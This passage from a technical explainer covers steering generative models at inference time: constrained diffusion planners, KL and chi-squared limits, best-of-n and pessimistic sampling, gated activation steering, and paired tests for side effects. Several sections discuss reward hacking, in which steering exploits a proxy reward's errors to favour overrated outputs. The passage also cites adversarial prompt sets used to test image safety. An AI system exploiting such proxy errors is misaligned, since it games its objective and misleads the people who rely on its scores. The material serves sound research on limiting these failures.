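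The problem gets worse as the plan gets longer. If each of $M$ segments chose left or right independently, the probability that they all agreed would be $2^{-(M-1)}$, which is less than 1% for eight segments. In practice, neighbouring segments influence each other during sampling, so the probability falls more slowly.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a very large maze, generating 20 plans for each of five tasks. With CompDiffuser, an existing method of this kind, only 15% to 60% of the plans avoided the walls, depending on the task. Another method, CDGS, generates many candidates and discards the poor ones. It produced more valid plans, though not consistently, and they tended to follow the same route.

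Lee and colleagues' own method adds two error terms that measure realism. For the first, the method adds noise to the predicted plan, uses the generator to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. The generator should restore a realistic plan accurately and alter an unrealistic one. The second term measures disagreement between neighbouring segments. They report higher success rates than earlier segment-based planners, and sampling about ten times as fast as methods that search through candidates.

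The theoretical support for using the reconstruction error is weaker than the practical result. Lee and colleagues show that a weighted sum of these errors over all noise levels limits how improbable a plan can be. Their method uses the error at only one noise level, and lowering that error doesn't guarantee that the sum falls. The error also measures only how typical a plan is for the generator. If a door in the building has been newly locked, the plan that scores as most realistic might still go through it.

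### Hard constraints

A weighted collision penalty doesn't rule out collisions, because a large enough gain in another term can outweigh it. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao et al., 2023) replaces the penalty with a constraint. The developer defines a function $b(s)$ that is positive at safe positions, zero at an obstacle's boundary and negative inside it. At every denoising step, the method solves a small optimisation problem to find the change closest to the generator's own that keeps $b$ from falling too fast, or makes it rise if the point is unsafe. By the end of sampling, every point in the plan should lie outside the obstacles that $b$ describes.

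The constraint can trap points on the wrong side of an obstacle. Early in sampling the plan is mostly noise, so its points are scattered over the whole map. Suppose that one of them lies to the left of a pillar and the generator moves it right, to join its neighbours. When the point reaches the pillar, the constraint removes the part of the movement that leads inside. If $u$ is the intended movement and $n$ is the direction into the pillar, what remains is

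$$u - (u \cdot n)\,n.$$

If the generator pushes the point straight at the pillar, $u$ is parallel to $n$ and no motion remains. The point stays at the boundary while its neighbours settle on the other side.

Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. The finished plan satisfies the constraint at every listed position, but it may require the robot to jump from one side of the pillar to the other between two time steps. A robot that tried to move in a straight line between those two positions would hit the pillar.

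They therefore proposed variants that relax the constraint early in sampling, or tighten it gradually, and enforce it fully only towards the end. Points can then pass through an obstacle before the constraint is fully enforced. But the later the constraint takes effect, the less time the generator has to smooth out the corrections. A test of such a planner has to check the safety of each point, the distance between consecutive points, and the path between them.

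## Ways to limit the side effects

The most general protection against side effects is to keep the steered distribution close to the base distribution, because this limits every change, including those nobody measures. Developers usually do this by penalizing or capping the KL divergence between the two. This weakens the steering, and the protection is incomplete in ways that are easy to calculate.

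### What a KL limit allows

KL divergence is an average, so a drastic change to a small part of the distribution adds little to it. Suppose steering changes the probability of some kind of output from $q$ to $\alpha$ and leaves the relative odds of all other outputs alone. The divergence is then

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q},$$

and no other way of reaching $\alpha$ has a smaller one. The tilt that made the invented chatbot less toxic had a divergence of 0.17 nats. A cap at that level would stop steering from raising a property from 50% to 80%. But it would allow a reply that normally occurs once in a million to occur 1.9% of the time. It would also allow every mention of a group that appears in 10% of texts to disappear, since that takes only 0.105 nats.

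Whether steering does this kind of damage depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, a distribution can have an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base distribution and no more true reward. This can happen if it occasionally produces an output that the proxy greatly overrates. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward.

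Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both seemed light-tailed. They also searched for strings that would fool the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward. Capping the score removes any heavy tail, though the capped score can still be wrong.

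### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)^2\right],$$

where $p$ is the base distribution and $q$ the steered one. Squaring the ratio makes it very expensive to multiply the probability of a rare output:

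| Change in a property's probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 10% to 0 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 50 |

This matters because a reward model learns mostly from ordinary outputs and is least reliable on rare ones. The distribution that best balances the average score against a chi-squared penalty of strength $\beta$ is

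$$p(x)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, and outputs that score below $\lambda$ never appear. Huang and colleagues call their method inference-time pessimism. It draws $n$ replies, uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$, and then goes through the replies, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, until it accepts one. If four replies score 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, their shares are 0%, 18%, 38% and 43%. Best-of-4 would always return the last.

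Their theory compares the two methods with any better distribution that a developer might hope to match. Let $C$ be the average factor by which that distribution multiplies the probability of its outputs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the score on ordinary outputs. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

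Drawing more samples shrinks the first part, because a good reply is more likely to be among them, but increases the second, because a badly overrated reply is also more likely to be. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both parts are 0.1 at $n = 100$, but at $n = 10{,}000$ the first is 0.001 and the second is 1. With a well-chosen $\beta$, pessimism keeps the bound at $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, or about 0.03, however large $n$ becomes. An ordinary exponential tilt can fail to meet this bound whatever its weight.

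The measured benefit is largest when the reward model is poor. Huang and colleagues steered Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems, drawing up to 8,192 samples per question. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the unsteered model.

| Size of reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
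| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because pessimism used the best $\beta$ while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 samples. Many of the differences across the tasks were not statistically significant. The developer also has to choose $\beta$, which requires some outputs with true scores, just as HedgeTune requires them for best-of-n.

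*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that average true reward is the wrong measure of success when people only compare pairs of replies. It uses win rate instead, and measures a reward model's error by how often the model picks the wrong one of two ordinary replies. In this setting, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal, and pessimism can do much worse.

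The paper also proposes a safer variant. The system draws $N$ replies and returns a random one from the top $N/M$, so with $N = 1{,}600$ and $M = 16$ it picks one of the best 100. No reply can become more than $M$ times as likely as before, and extra samples don't increase the risk. The paper proves the variant free of reward hacking in this sense. However, too large an $M$ causes the same trouble as too large an $n$, so the developer still has to tune $M$. The evidence is theoretical.

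Win rate is also a poor measure of rare, dangerous replies, because each one counts as a single lost comparison, just as a dull reply does. If a system gives dangerous replies 1% of the time, they lower its win rate by at most one percentage point.

Both methods limit how much steering can amplify an output, but neither prevents it from removing one. In the table of divergences, the chi-squared penalty is the same for erasing a property found in 10% of outputs as for doubling its frequency, whereas the KL penalty is more than twice as large for erasing it. The top-$N/M$ rule discards everything below its cut-off. With $M = 8.5$, it gives the same average rank as best-of-16 and roughly halves the largest possible amplification, but its KL divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. These methods are therefore better suited to developers concerned about overrated outputs than to those concerned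 about dialects disappearing.

### Steering only when needed

Most requests to a general-purpose system are harmless, so a sampler that steers every response causes side effects with no benefit in most cases. A gate avoids this by applying steering only when it detects a need. Gating helps most with methods that otherwise steer regardless of the content, such as basic activation steering.

Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, add a gate to Safe Latent Diffusion. They point out that the original method pushes hardest where the prompt's prediction differs most from the unsafe one, although unsafe content is more likely where the two agree. SP-Guard works in two stages:

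1. During the first 10 of 50 steps, it leaves the image alone and computes the cosine between the prompt's direction and the direction of each unsafe concept. The highest average cosine is the prompt's risk score.
2. In the remaining steps, it subtracts the unsafe direction with a strength proportional to the risk score. It does so only in the 10% of the array where that direction is largest, and pushes harder where the prompt points the same way. The overall strength starts at 4 and later falls to 1 to avoid artefacts.

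Yu and Moon compared it with two presets of Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe rates are averages over four safety classifiers. I2P is the prompt set from the original Safe Latent Diffusion tests, and the next three sets come from research on attacks. The perceptual distance is between each steered image and the unsteered image for the same prompt.

| Measure (lower is better) | Unsteered | Strong preset | Maximum preset | SP-Guard |
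|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, I2P | 25.16% | 11.56% | 9.97% | 11.23% |
| Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell | 78.51% | 52.73% | 33.83% | 25.45% |
| Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | 67.25% | 52.18% | 41.92% | 48.58% |
| Unsafe, UnlearnDiff | 27.20% | 15.51% | 13.36% | 15.09% |
| Perceptual distance, I2P | – | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| FID, ordinary captions | 19.36 | 25.83 | 33.85 | 20.78 |

SP-Guard was at least slightly safer than the strong preset on all four sets and raised FID by 1.4 points instead of 6.5. The maximum preset was safer than SP-Guard on three of the four sets, so the gate reduces protection somewhat. The perceptual distance is harder to interpret, because on unsafe prompts it also includes the changes the method is supposed to make. Measuring it on ordinary captions would have shown the side effects directly. Yu and Moon also didn't test the risk score and the mask separately, so it is unclear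 which contributes more.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, gate activation steering at every token. For each layer, they train a small classifier to tell the activations of 32 toxic sentences from those of 32 neutral ones. During generation the classifier gives each token's activation $t$ a probability $h$ of being toxic, and the layer passes on

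$$(1-h)\,t + h\,T(t),$$

where $T$ is any existing steering method. When $h$ is near 0 the activation hardly changes.

They then compared methods under the same limits on measured damage. They ran each method at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering the score on a general knowledge test by more than 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the outputs for a difference-of-means vector.

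| Model | Unsteered | Vector alone | Vector with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate slowed generation by 2% to 6% compared with the vector alone. In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the ungated vector made the model continue a fairy tale with a passage about computer code, while the gated version continued the story. On an image model, the gate detected which prompts involved the unwanted object but usually couldn't locate the object in the picture, so the steering spread over the rest of the image.

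These results are good evidence that gating preserves general ability, but they do not show whether it protects minority dialects, which Wikipedia text and exam questions hardly test. The gate learns from labelled toxic sentences, as the biased detoxification classifiers of 2021 did, and could be biased in the same way.

### When the gate is wrong

If a gate misses a harmful request, that request goes unsteered, and if it opens for a harmless one, that request gets the full side effect. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the gate opens for 95% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It steers 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also steers 198 harmless requests, so about two thirds of the steering is unnecessary. This is still far better than steering all 9,900 harmless requests, if the developer can accept the five misses.

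The gate may raise more false alarms for some groups of users than for others. If one dialect accounts for 10% of harmless requests and the gate opens for 11% of those but only 1% of the rest, more than half of the unnecessary steering affects speakers of that dialect. An average over all harmless requests would barely show this disparity, because the gate leaves 98% of them untouched.

A gradual gate, such as the one in Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' method, makes both errors less harmful because an uncertain classifier produces a moderate push. A classifier that has learned nothing outputs values near 0.5 everywhere, which amounts to ordinary steering at about half strength.

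### Adding a term for each side effect

The obvious remedy for a known side effect is to score the affected property too. In an earlier example, a toxicity term cut texts about a minority group from 10% of the output to 7.1%. Adding a term that scores 1 for such texts, with a weight of 0.38, multiplies their probability relative to other texts by 1.46 and restores their share to 10%.

The new term works against the old one because it promotes some texts that the classifier flags, which raises the flagged share of all output from 1.2% to 1.5%. The new term also restores only the number of texts about the group, not their content. The classifier flagged 40% of these texts before steering and flags only 8% now. If the classifier flags a dialect by mistake, that dialect is still disappearing from the output, and the new term doesn't measure this loss.

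Adding a term to the objective does help with the property that the term measures, as in Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment and in factored guidance for images. With a budget, as in Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, the developer doesn't have to guess the new term's weight.

But each added term can create another gradient conflict, and success in the maze tests fell as obstacles were added. Single-category guidance avoids conflict between harms by ignoring all but one at each step. Selection methods avoid opposing gradients, but they divide a limited improvement among more terms.

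A term can also protect properties that nobody has listed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built a second version of their method that trains the gate and the steering function together while the language model stays frozen. Its training objective includes a penalty on any change to the model's activations for a set of neutral control sentences:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert \hat a_i - a_i\big\rVert^2,$$

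where $a_i$ and $\hat a_i$ are the average activations for sentence $i$ before and after steering. Without this penalty, the gate opened almost fully for every input. With it, the second version reduced toxicity about as well as the separately trained gate. The penalty covers tone, grammar and anything else that the activations represent, but only for inputs that resemble the control sentences.

### Testing for side effects

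Adding terms to the objective only limits side effects that someone has already found, so it depends on testing. The best way to start is to compare a steered and an unsteered output generated from the same prompt and the same random numbers. For an image model, this means using the same starting noise. For a language model, it means using the same random seed, so that both versions pick the same token wherever steering has not changed the probabilities much.

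Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, explain why pairing saves samples. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two versions' scores on the same prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)_{\text{separate}} = \mathrm{Var}(a-b)_{\text{shared}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)_{\text{shared}},$$

where the labels say whether the two versions use separate or shared random numbers. If the versions tend to succeed and fail together, the covariance is positive and the shared design is less noisy. In tests on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, shared random numbers led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect the largest benefit when the models are similar, which suits a comparison between a model and its own steered version. The benefit probably shrinks in long texts, because the two versions continue from different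 words once one token differs.

The evaluator has to be independent of the steering, so a detector that has become a term can no longer do the job.

The measurements have to include attributes that aren't scored by any term in the objective. Some, such as length, reading difficulty or the variety of colours in an image, can be calculated with fixed formulas, while others, such as the perceived age and gender of the people in a picture, need classifiers. People should also compare some pairs of steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which is which and describe any differences, because a list of attributes can't include an effect that nobody has thought of.

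When testing for side effects, the choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measurements. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a side effect can only show up on prompts where the affected behaviour can appear. Cooking questions, for example, won't reveal a change in political opinions. The paper steers each behaviour in turn and measures all the others, which gives a table of cross-effects.

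A useful report also separates harmful changes from beneficial ones. Siu and colleagues did this for 990 measurements of behaviours they had not steered, and found 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases of no change. The harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of the total squared change, so they were larger as well as more common. The report should also break the results down by dialect, by the group that a prompt mentions, and by whether a gate opened.

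Finally, the developer should repeat the test at several weights, from very weak steering to the point where the output breaks down. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* fits a straight line to the judged score as the strength increases and uses the line's slope as the size of the effect. This helps separate a real trend from noise, but a straight line can hide an effect that reverses direction, as in the earlier sycophancy example. Plotting the individual points would show the reversal.

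### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose 1% of unsteered replies contain a false medical claim, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of prompts is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a-b)}{(0.02-0.01)^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a reply with a false claim and 0 otherwise. With separate random numbers the variance is $0.01\times0.99 + 0.02\times0.98 = 0.0295$, so the test needs about 2,300 prompts.

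Suppose that, with shared random numbers, steering adds a false claim to 1.1% of replies and removes one from 0.1%. The variance is then $0.012 - 0.01^2 = 0.0119$, and about 930 prompts are enough, 60% fewer than without shared random numbers. The approximation is rough because only about 11 of the 930 pairs would differ, so a careful developer would use more prompts.

Testing many attributes or reporting results for small groups requires many more pairs. A developer who checks 20 attributes at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average even if steering changes nothing. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests prevents this but raises the requirement to about 1,800 pairs. A separate result for a dialect that makes up 5% of traffic would require 1,800 pairs in that dialect, or about 36,000 randomly chosen prompts, so it is better to collect prompts for each group deliberately.

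This kind of test can't reliably detect very rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 replies, a developer needs about 30,000 steered replies with no cases. If the developer changes a weight or adds a term in response to the results, the next test needs new prompts, because the new settings may work only on the old ones.
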